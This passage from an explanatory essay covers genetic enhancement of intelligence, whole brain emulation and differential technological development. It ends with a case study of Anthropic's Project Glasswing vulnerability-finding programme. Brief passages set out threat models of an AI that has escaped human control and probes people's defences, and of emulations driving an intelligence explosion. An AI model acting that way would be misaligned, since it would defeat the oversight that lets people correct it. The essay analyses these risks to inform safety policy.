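Iterated embryo selection would allow larger gains than choosing among one set of siblings. A laboratory would score a group of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. It would combine these into new embryos and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the eggs and sperm might mature within six months, so ten generations of selection could take about five years instead of two or three centuries.

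If each round of selection added 5 IQ points, ten rounds would add 50. The real total would probably be lower, because selection gradually uses up genetic variation, and breeding from a few embryos brings out harmful recessive genes unless the laboratory starts with many donors. The children would also be less closely related to the parents who raise them.

Benson-Tilsen prefers to select chromosomes or reproductive cells before they form an embryo. He calculates that if a genetic score explains about a ninth of the variance in IQ, selecting for a score ten standard deviations higher would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. For a child of average donors, that is less than half the gain needed to reach his target IQ of 205. Reaching it would take a more predictive score, even stronger selection or exceptional donors.

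EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. Benson-Tilsen traces the difficulty to the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. An embryo develops healthily only if the egg and sperm carry the right pattern of these marks, which scientists do not fully understand and cannot yet reproduce reliably.

Editing would change the DNA directly. A tool such as CRISPR cuts the DNA at a chosen place, and the sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut. Edited embryos have already led to live births, as Karavani and colleagues mention, but editing for intelligence is much harder. An editor has to change the variant that causes higher intelligence, which researchers usually have not identified, whereas selection can use any variant that tends to accompany higher intelligence, even if a neighbouring one is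 the cause. If each correct edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits, and every edit risks damage elsewhere in the genome. Gwern wrote that current methods could safely make only a few edits.

| Method | Status | Possible gain in IQ | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting among IVF embryos | on sale | about 3 to 7 points from ten embryos | few embryos and weak scores |
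| Selecting among a hundred embryos from laboratory-grown eggs | not available | about 6 to 12 points | growing human eggs |
| Iterated selection | not available | possibly 50 points or more | healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells |
| Editing embryos | possible for a few changes | very small at present | unknown causes and damage to DNA |
| Editing adult brain cells | not available | at most 30 to 45 points, according to Benson-Tilsen | reaching enough cells safely |

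### Why the proposal needs decades

A child selected as an embryo in late 2026 would be born in 2027 and could begin research at about 22, in 2049. Iterated selection would take longer. Gwern thought it was more than ten years away and might not be feasible for decades. If it became usable in 2036, and a laboratory needed a few years to run the cycles, the first children born from it would start research in the early 2060s. They would then need time to solve a problem that no one before them had solved.

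AI development moves much faster. Even if computing speed doubled only once a year, as in the slower version of the earlier example, it would grow about a millionfold in twenty years. So unless the loop stalls early or governments halt it, the children would grow up in a world that powerful AI had already transformed.

People who favour augmentation disagree about whether there is time for it. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's survey on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who had researched augmentation for years before moving to AI safety doubted there was time for even one generation. Benson-Tilsen thinks there probably is, and adds that delaying AGI helps only if people have a way out. This is a fair challenge to those who want a halt without a plan for ending it, but it also means his proposal needs a halt of about thirty-five years or more.

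One participant in the same discussion suggested that near-future AI could help develop the technology. This might shorten the wait by speeding up laboratory work, but it would not make children grow up faster, and it would require AI that is good at biological research while AI development is supposed to be on hold. Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults, the best periods for learning have passed, and a newly enhanced adult might still need about ten years to master a new field.

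Ordinary researchers would also have those thirty-five years. If they could solve the safety problem in that time, augmentation would add little. It would be decisive only if the problem is too hard for people of present ability, however many work on it and for however long. Benson-Tilsen believes it is, but this is mainly a judgement about the philosophy involved, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle it in advance.

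*Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* raises a different objection, that a person with an IQ of 200 could not control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. That is probably true in a direct contest, but during a halt no such AI would exist yet, and the enhanced researchers would be trying to design a safe one before anyone built one. The objection is much more serious if the halt fails before they are old enough to do this work.

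### Health, fairness and wisdom

Selecting among ordinary embryos carries limited biological risk, since any of them might have been implanted anyway. The main dangers come from IVF itself and from choosing on misleading information. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined breast cancer scores, advises against routinely using such scores alone to choose embryos, partly because the long-term effects on children's health are unknown. Iterated selection and heavy editing would be far riskier. They would give children who could not consent combinations of genes that no human has ever had. Robert Sparrow calls repeated selection in the laboratory "in vitro eugenics", a term quoted in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*.

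Evolution also gives a reason for caution, because if a simple genetic change made people more intelligent without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have spread it already. Benson-Tilsen replies that selection was too weak to remove every harmful mutation, and that some old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that needs more energy is less of a problem where food is plentiful. His reply makes large gains plausible, but only experience with real children could show that they are safe.

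Selecting for one trait can also change others. According to Karavani and colleagues, higher intelligence is genetically correlated with a greater risk of autism and anorexia, but a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. They also point out that breeding for production has caused serious health problems in dairy cattle and chickens. Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, replies in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that harmful trade-offs are rare and that selecting against one disease often reduces the risk of others. This is reassuring about diseases but does not address the link between intelligence and autism. Parents can select for several traits at once, but the gain in each is smaller. With four unrelated traits of equal weight, each gain is halved, so 5 points become 2.5.

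Access would be unequal too. IVF is expensive, and *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* notes that scores work best for populations like those in the original studies. People of non-European descent, whom those studies underrepresent, would therefore benefit less. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues found that US law allowed selection for traits such as intelligence, while Britain, Israel and China restricted embryo testing to medical purposes. Public funding could widen access. But the plan to rescue humanity from AI depends more on extremely able people than on equal access, and a small group far more intelligent than everyone else might hold great power.

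Finally, a more intelligent person does not necessarily make wiser choices. Benson-Tilsen wants to increase wisdom and judgement as well, but the scores predict IQ, which he calls a very imperfect stand-in for problem-solving ability. The children might also have no interest in AI safety. MIRI was unsure whether iterated selection would help at all. A smarter population might handle AI more wisely, but it might also build dangerous AI sooner, because work on AGI is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe. A halt would reduce this danger while it lasted, but afterwards the same talent would be available to anyone who wanted to resume AGI development.

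## Emulating human brains before building superhuman AI

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a computer model that reproduces its behaviour. Some people who worry about AI think the first superhuman minds should be emulated humans, who would surpass ordinary people by running faster or in greater numbers than biology allows. An emulated adult could start work at once, while genetically enhanced children would take two decades to grow up.

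An emulation would start with the values of the person scanned, so its makers could choose someone they trusted and would not have to work out how to put human values into a program. They could also compare the emulation with the original person and with what is known about people in general. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) mentions a related hope, that AI with a brain-like design would be easier to align with human values.

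Both advantages depend on how accurately the emulation copies the original brain. An emulation that reasoned well but had lost whatever made the original person kind would be capable, and its values would be unknown.

### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap after a workshop in Oxford. It covers the following steps:

- **Preserve.** Technicians fix the brain chemically so that its fine structure survives, then cut it into very thin slices. This destroys the brain, but scanning a living one in enough detail looks much harder, and implants sample only a tiny fraction of its cells.
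- **Scan.** Electron microscopes photograph every slice. The workshop's consensus was that each image point should cover about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide.
- **Reconstruct.** Software aligns the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass on signals. It must then estimate from their appearance how each cell and synapse behaves.
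- **Simulate.** A computer updates the state of every neuron from moment to moment, and connects the brain to a simulated body and surroundings.
- **Validate.** Researchers test each stage on cases where they know the right answer, such as artificial slices of a computer-generated network. They could also train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers the training.

The plan assumes that processes below some level of detail matter only through their overall effect. For example, software that emulates an old games console can ignore the electric currents in the console's chips because only the logic affects the game. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed this level between spiking neurons and metabolism in the table below.

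| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year on a $1 million computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 to 2023 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| Metabolism (chemical concentrations) | 1 million | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |
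| Single molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 to 2201 |

The years show only when enough processing power to emulate a human brain would become affordable if past trends continued. The earlier year is based on the trend for supercomputers and the later one on the trend for ordinary computers. A billion-dollar project could start 11 to 19 years sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulating a human brain should be possible before mid-century if a model of the brain's electrical state is enough.

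They expected raw computing power to be one of the main obstacles. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the connections between chips tighter limits on hardware, and a lack of biological data a more fundamental problem than either.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. Suppose ten neurons connect to an eleventh, which fires when its voltage rises by 15 millivolts. Ten simultaneous signals will make it fire if each connection adds 2 millivolts but not if each adds 1, even though the connectome is the same in both cases.

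Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the molecules at each synapse. Hormones and other chemicals that spread through the brain can change how whole circuits respond, and most models leave them out.

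Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons, in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a validated emulation of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that stimulated its neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses.

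Recordings of brain activity could supply some of the missing values, but no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts recorded about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. Physical limits will probably rule out complete recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

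Wiring alone still explains a surprising amount in flies. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the adult fly brain, giving every neuron the same electrical properties and setting the overall connection strength by trial and error. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and touches, and identified pathways for feeding and grooming. But as Mineault notes, fly brains are very similar to one another and their wiring determines much of what flies do, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. An emulation meant to preserve someone's values would have to capture what that person has learned.

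### Flies, worms and a cubic millimetre of mouse

In October 2024 a large collaboration published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. It contains 139,255 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, and over 50 million synapses. A 2025 map of a male fly, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, also covers the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, and contains 166,691 neurons. Checking and correcting this map by hand took an estimated 44 person-years.

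*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents the best result for mammals, the wiring and activity of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The volume is about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain and contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded over 70,000 of the mouse's neurons while it watched videos, as *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes. Researchers rarely have both kinds of data from one animal, which they can use to study how structure relates to function.

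Working models are much less complete than the maps. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the roundworm, simulates 136 neurons in a virtual body and reproduces the animal's zigzag crawl towards food. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms that could predict brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

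In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating beside a model of its brain. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends simulated tastes and touches to the brain model and reads the activity of a few output neurons. It converts this activity into commands such as "turn" or "walk" for controllers that can already move the legs like a real fly's. The developers set the strength of the links between the brain model and the body by hand, and the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

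Because the controllers generate so much of the fly's behaviour, the video reveals little about the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would look much the same. The neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a simulated worm connectome to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports. Their set-up differs from Eon's because they trained an extra network to translate between worm and fly, but it still shows that lifelike movement does not require the right brain. Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, agreed that the virtual fly is not a full copy.

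### Imitation and emulation

A simulation reproduces a system's behavior, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it had none.

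This distinction matters for safety because an imitation is reliable only in situations like those it learned from. No one has thought thousands of times faster than other people or worked alongside thousands of copies of themselves, so the imitation would have no data on how the original person behaved in those conditions. An accurate emulation would at least react to them as that person would.

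Validation therefore requires more than convincing behaviour. The model should predict brain activity that its builders did not use to tune it, and respond as the animal does when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off. It should also do better than a randomly wired network attached to the same body, a control that the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggested after Brunton's experiment. The field has no agreed standard for validation yet, and Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for one after Eon's announcement.

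### From the fly to the human brain

Using Sandberg and Bostrom's round figure of 100 billion neurons, a human brain has about 718,000 times as many neurons as the mapped fly brain:

100,000,000,000 / 139,255 ≈ 718,000

The gap in synapses is even larger. The human brain has an estimated 10^15, about 20 million times the fly's 50 million. At the proofreading rate achieved for the male fly connectome, checking a human connectome would take about 26 million person-years. Recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost about $10 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

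The largest complete connectome grew from the worm's 302 neurons in 1986 to the fly's 139,255 in 2024, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that pace, the first human connectome would arrive around 2108. If the number of neurons mapped doubled every year, it would arrive around 2044. The slower pace is estimated from only two data points, and AI has already made tracing far cheaper, so the faster pace is possible, but even a finished connectome would not be an emulation.

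Eon is much more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. That is about 500 times as many neurons as a fly has, and no current project aims to map more than 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain.

### Whether emulation could come first

Bostrom later raised what is probably the best-known objection to putting emulation first. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he warned that emulation research might reveal some of the brain's methods before scientists could copy a whole brain, and that AI developers could use those methods straight away. The resulting brain-inspired AI would not have a particular person's values, and its makers might not understand it well. He thought it could be more dangerous than either an emulation or AI designed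 from scratch.

The 2008 roadmap listed the use of partial results in AI as one benefit of the research. But Sandberg and Bostrom also argued there that an emulation needs accurate data on the brain's parts and how they affect one another, and much less understanding of how the whole produces intelligence. Supporters could therefore fund brain preservation, microscopes and tracing software, which reveal little about how to build AI. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Peter Eckersley and Sandberg similarly argued, tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them.

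That reply is weaker now that wiring has turned out not to be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn how structure determines function in small animals and apply those rules to larger brains. Rules relating a synapse's appearance to its strength would probably not help AI developers much, but a discovery about how the cortex learns might.

Defenders can also point out that AI has advanced rapidly without a detailed map of the brain, so further brain research may not speed it up much. This seems right, but the same rapid progress makes emulation very unlikely to arrive first. AI already contributes substantially to AI research, whereas nobody has a validated emulation of a worm. Like genetic enhancement, the plan would require halting AI development, probably for decades. AI could shorten the wait by helping to build emulations, but AI good enough to solve most of the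 remaining problems might be the technology the plan was meant to delay.

Bostrom also doubted the plan because emulations would probably go on to build superhuman AI, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that building AI first carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and introducing emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. Developing emulations first would then be safer only if it cut the later risk from AI to below about 11 per cent. Bostrom thought the plan attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about how ordinary humans would handle AI.

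### Explosions driven by emulations

Emulations could also start an intelligence explosion themselves. Once one skilled researcher has been emulated, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow, without training anyone new. If an emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, a data centre capable of 10^21 could run a thousand copies at human speed or, if its internal connections were fast enough, one copy at a thousand times human speed.

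Speeding up researchers increases progress more than adding researchers does. In Jones's equation with λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make only ten times as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work. If the original researchers instead think and experiment a hundred times as fast, they make a hundred times as much progress.

The same difference affects the growth exponent. Let A measure how efficiently emulation software uses a fixed amount of computing power. If researchers use each improvement to run more copies, the exponent is 1 + λ − β, as it is for AI. If they use it to run the existing copies faster, the exponent is 2 − β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the exponent is 0.9 for extra copies, so the growth rate would fall over time, and 1.4 for extra speed, so growth would explode. Physical experiments would slow that explosion, because they do not speed up along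 with the researchers.

The software could improve only until it reached the minimum detail needed to preserve the person, but that limit might be far off. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may include more detail than necessary, since nobody will yet know what is safe to leave out. If the first one modelled metabolism and researchers then found that spiking neurons were enough, the required computing power would fall ten-million-fold, but the required memory only 125-fold. The same computer could then hold 125 emulations, each running up to 80,000 times as fast as the first if data could move between its chips quickly enough.

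Eckersley and Sandberg argued that brain emulation would be safer if it came early, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. By that reasoning, a long wait for emulation would make the plan riskier unless governments also limited computing power.

Emulations' human values might not prevent an intelligence explosion. Like people at AI companies today, a well-meaning emulation might work on superhuman AI because it believed a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. Owners could also copy only the most obedient emulations or edit their motives. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through a thousand years in one calendar year, and nobody knows whether a person's values would last that long.

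Developers could avoid much of this by running only a few emulations, and only at human speed. These limits might prevent an explosion by slowing research, but governments could also slow AI research without emulating brains.

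## Developing protective technologies first

Emulating brains before building superhuman AI is one choice about the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed a general policy for such choices, called differential technological development. It means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

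Bostrom proposed developing protective technologies first because he expected bans on dangerous ones to be violated. He thought that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably could not be prevented while many states act independently. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can tolerate a few violations because they do little harm, but a single release of self-replicating nanomachines could be fatal. Governments can still influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors developed as early as possible, and biological weapons as late as possible.

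### From vaccines to AI tools

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea to "differential intellectual progress". They wanted society's wisdom, philosophical sophistication and understanding of risks to advance faster than its technological power. By that standard, a better theory of what could go wrong with AI counts as progress even if nobody builds anything with it.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) turned the idea into a framework for governments and funders, modelled on climate policy. It distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Defensive technologies limit the harm that another technology can do, as vaccines do against engineered viruses. Safety technologies make the risky technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. Substitutes offer similar benefits at lower risk, as solar panels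 do for coal. The approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version was retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) and keeps both conditions.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider audience with his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) describes it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin's version, d/acc, stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants faster progress in physical, biological, cyber and information defence, but only through technologies that do not give a central authority more power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that the two aims belong together because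 democratic institutions do best where defence is easy. He expects conditions that make attack easy to lead to either a catastrophe or a protector who takes power permanently.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt apply similar reasoning to AI itself in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They want people to speed up AI applications that forecast and check facts, help negotiate and verify agreements, or address particular dangers, for example by detecting new pathogens. Developers can do this by collecting specialised training data, building software around existing models, or persuading AI companies to reserve computing power for these uses. They can also start without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires consensus.

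### How the order of arrival changes the danger

If a dangerous capability arrives in year 4 and the protection against it arrives in year 6, society is exposed for two years. If all research goes twice as fast, they arrive in years 2 and 3, and the exposure falls to one year. If only protective research goes twice as fast, the protection arrives in year 3, a year before the danger, and society is never exposed.

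This leaves out the time people need to adopt a protection. Hospitals have to buy a vaccine and give it to patients, and companies have to test and install a software update. The last column of the table assumes that adoption takes two years however fast the research goes.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Exposure with instant adoption | Exposure with two-year adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
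| None | year 4 | year 6 | 2 years | 4 years |
| All research twice as fast | year 2 | year 3 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Protective research twice as fast | year 4 | year 3 | none | 1 year |
| Dangerous research half as fast | year 8 | year 6 | none | none |

If the danger would otherwise arrive in year D and the protection in year P, speeding up all research by a factor s gives

exposure = (P − D)/s + a

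where a is the adoption time. In an intelligence explosion s becomes very large, so the first term shrinks towards zero and almost all the exposure comes from slow adoption. At ten times the present speed, society is still exposed for 2.2 years.

More dangers would also overlap. Suppose research at its present speed produces one new danger of this kind every year, and society has no protection against each one for four years. Society is then exposed to four dangers at any time. At ten times the speed, ten appear every year and each goes without protection for 2.2 years, so society is exposed to 22 at once. Speeding up research in general therefore shortens each exposure but leaves society worse protected, unless institutions speed up as well.

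The example also treats the two lines of research as independent, but sometimes a protection can't be developed until the danger exists. Vaccine designers, for example, usually need to know the virus. Suppose the danger arrives in year 4, and work on the protection can begin only then and normally takes two years. Doubling the speed of that work would deliver the protection in year 5, leaving one year of exposure even if everyone adopted it instantly.

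### Protection and prevention

Most of these technologies would protect people from what an intelligence explosion produces without affecting the explosion itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI capable of accelerating research will compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Besides AI takeover, they list dangers such as new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that use AI to hold power. They also argue that people cannot leave all these problems to future AI systems. Good air filters and secure software would better prepare the world for such a period, but they would not change the growth exponent or the generation time.

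| Technology | Main protection | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, air filters and pathogen monitoring | against natural and engineered pandemics | none |
| Forecasting and fact-checking tools | against bad decisions and deception | none by themselves |
| Secure software and networks | against hacking by people or AI systems | indirect, because rivals find it harder to steal advanced models |
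| Negotiation and treaty-verification tools | against arms races | could make an agreement to slow the loop possible |
| Automated safety research | against AI systems with harmful aims | none directly |

Verification tools come closest to preventing a runaway intelligence explosion. Forethought points out that governments sometimes want an agreement but cannot trust one another to keep it. AI inspectors that check a rival's data centres without leaking its secrets could solve that problem, though they would not make an unwilling government agree. Good information security could also help, since a developer that slows down has less to fear if nobody can steal its best model and overtake it.

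### Cyber defence in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. Under Project Glasswing it gave early access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. OpenAI has also given vetted defenders more access to its models' cyber abilities than the public has, but Anthropic's published figures allow a closer test of whether such programmes work.

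The independent developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) that the restriction sounded necessary. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the model had already found thousands of severe flaws and that defenders had yet to deal with 99 per cent of them. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine that answered over the internet's standard connection protocol. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

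Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Several other partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Companies that used a publicly available Claude model to scan their code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

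Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, fared much worse. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported an estimated 530 severe flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. A severe flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. At that rate, a project that fixed one flaw at a time would need almost four years to fix a hundred.

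Later figures differ enormously depending on what they count.

| Flaws counted | Found | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Severe open-source flaws reported to maintainers, May | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| Verified flaws found by partners and Anthropic, October | over 135,000 | over 9,300 patches (7%) |
| Anthropic's open-source findings, September | 26,153 | 202 (0.8%) |
| Anthropic's open-source findings, November | 37,966 | 217 (0.6%) |

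Most of the October total comes from partners. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic considers this a large undercount. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives the number of patches and says that only 33 organisations supplied data. Outsiders cannot check these figures, and one patch may fix several flaws.

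The lower figures come from Anthropic's public ledger, which Patrick Garrity has followed for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software vulnerabilities. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the September count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic then added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes in two months.

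The 0.6 per cent figure makes the programme look worse than it is. Anthropic has made only 7,349 of the findings public, and the 217 fixes equal about 3 per cent of those. The ledger also misses some fixes, because developers do not always announce them. Even so, findings have grown much faster than recorded fixes. Some reports were also wrong or unhelpful. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

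It is harder to tell whether defenders gained an advantage over attackers. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Perhaps the fixes came in time, or attackers had easier targets and would never have used most of these flaws. A convincing test would compare successful attacks on software that defenders had scanned early with those on similar software that they had not scanned early. The published figures do not include this comparison.

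The best-supported conclusion is that early access helped organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it. For volunteer projects, it mainly moved the delay from finding flaws to fixing them, just as faster research in the example leaves adoption time unchanged. Anthropic warns that the interim period, when AI finds flaws quickly and people fix them slowly, brings new risks.

AI could shorten that delay too. Anthropic says many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. Another method is to remove unnecessary ways into a program, which reduces the danger from every flaw behind them, including flaws nobody has found. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic used Claude to look for such openings in 25 open-source projects. After one report, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for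 secure remote access, put about 20 per cent of its code out of reach of users who have not logged in. Buterin favours this kind of defence, which protects users without requiring anyone to decide who is trustworthy.

### When the same technology attacks and defends

Differential development requires telling protective technologies from dangerous ones, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview is both, because defenders and attackers alike must find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that the model's skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking tool, and delaying the dangerous skill would also have delayed a better programming assistant.

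Which technologies to promote and which to delay depends heavily on what one fears. Bostrom thought superintelligence especially worth promoting because it could reduce many other risks, for example by speeding up the development of defences against nanomachines. He acknowledged that it had its own dangers but argued that humanity would have to face them eventually anyway. Someone who fears an intelligence explosion would make superintelligence the first technology to delay.

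One reply is to sort applications, rather than the general models behind them, by whether they favor defense. An air filter is almost useless as a weapon, and a tool that rewrites old programs in a safer language helps defenders far more than attackers. Sorting works well for finished products, but it does not remove the incentive to build a stronger general model, and a successful application may increase that incentive by bringing in customers. Applications can also be ambiguous. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group seize power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with credible threats.

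Another reply, which Project Glasswing relies on, is to control who gets a dual-use technology first. Anthropic's new access programme, announced in October, has three tiers. The least restricted is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight control, and Anthropic vets them together with the US government. Such control can give defenders a head start even if the technology favours neither side. But it conflicts with d/acc's emphasis on decentralisation, because a company and a government decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. Buterin's worry that a central authority may itself be a source of danger applies here. However, if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as the maintainers who are still working through their reports.

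Restricting public access to a model does not stop the loop, because the developer can still use the model to build its successor. METR's measurements at Anthropic included unreleased models.

### Whether defence can win

Defence does not always have to be perfect. In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because air filters already slow its spread and 60 per cent of people wear masks or stay at home when a sensor detects the virus. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would normally infect three others, that filters halve transmission, and that the 60 per cent who take precautions infect nobody. Together, the two measures cut the average to 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 new infections per case, so the outbreak shrinks, whereas either measure alone would leave the average above one and the outbreak would grow.

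This works because an epidemic has to keep spreading. If one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, the attacker has the advantage. A defence that stops 99.9 per cent of attacks still has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a thousand independent attempts. Bostrom's nanomachines are a threat of this kind, and he thought they might be much easier to build than a reliable defence against them.

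Software falls in between. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, but a program contains a limited number, and a single fix can protect every copy. Anthropic hopes that defenders will eventually have a permanent advantage. That is plausible for programs whose owners update them promptly, but much less so for old equipment that nobody maintains. Information defence may be harder still. An AI system can learn to persuade people by trial and error because success is easy to measure. It is much harder to measure whether a person has become better at judging what is true.

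An AI system that had escaped human control would be harder to defend against than a virus, since it could search for gaps in people's defences. Secure networks and pandemic defences would still remove some of its options, and might be enough to stop a system only moderately more capable than people. Defences built beforehand offer much less assurance against a system that can invent new kinds of attack. People might not survive the first failure to learn from it, as they usually do when learning to control a technology.

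### How much time there is to reorder

Forethought thinks a dedicated effort might bring commercially attractive tools forward by only weeks or months, because companies are already building them. Neglected tools might arrive many months or even years earlier. It does not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades. When AI is advancing quickly, a few months could be enough to invent a protection before the corresponding danger arrives. But a three-month lead does not help much if adoption takes two years, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want people to prepare institutions in advance, for instance by making tools easier to use and building trust in them.

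Project Glasswing gives an idea of how long a head start can last. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. By that estimate, defenders would have 8 to 14 months from the project's launch in April. If the loop speeds up AI development, later head starts will probably be shorter unless the leading developer's advantage grows too.

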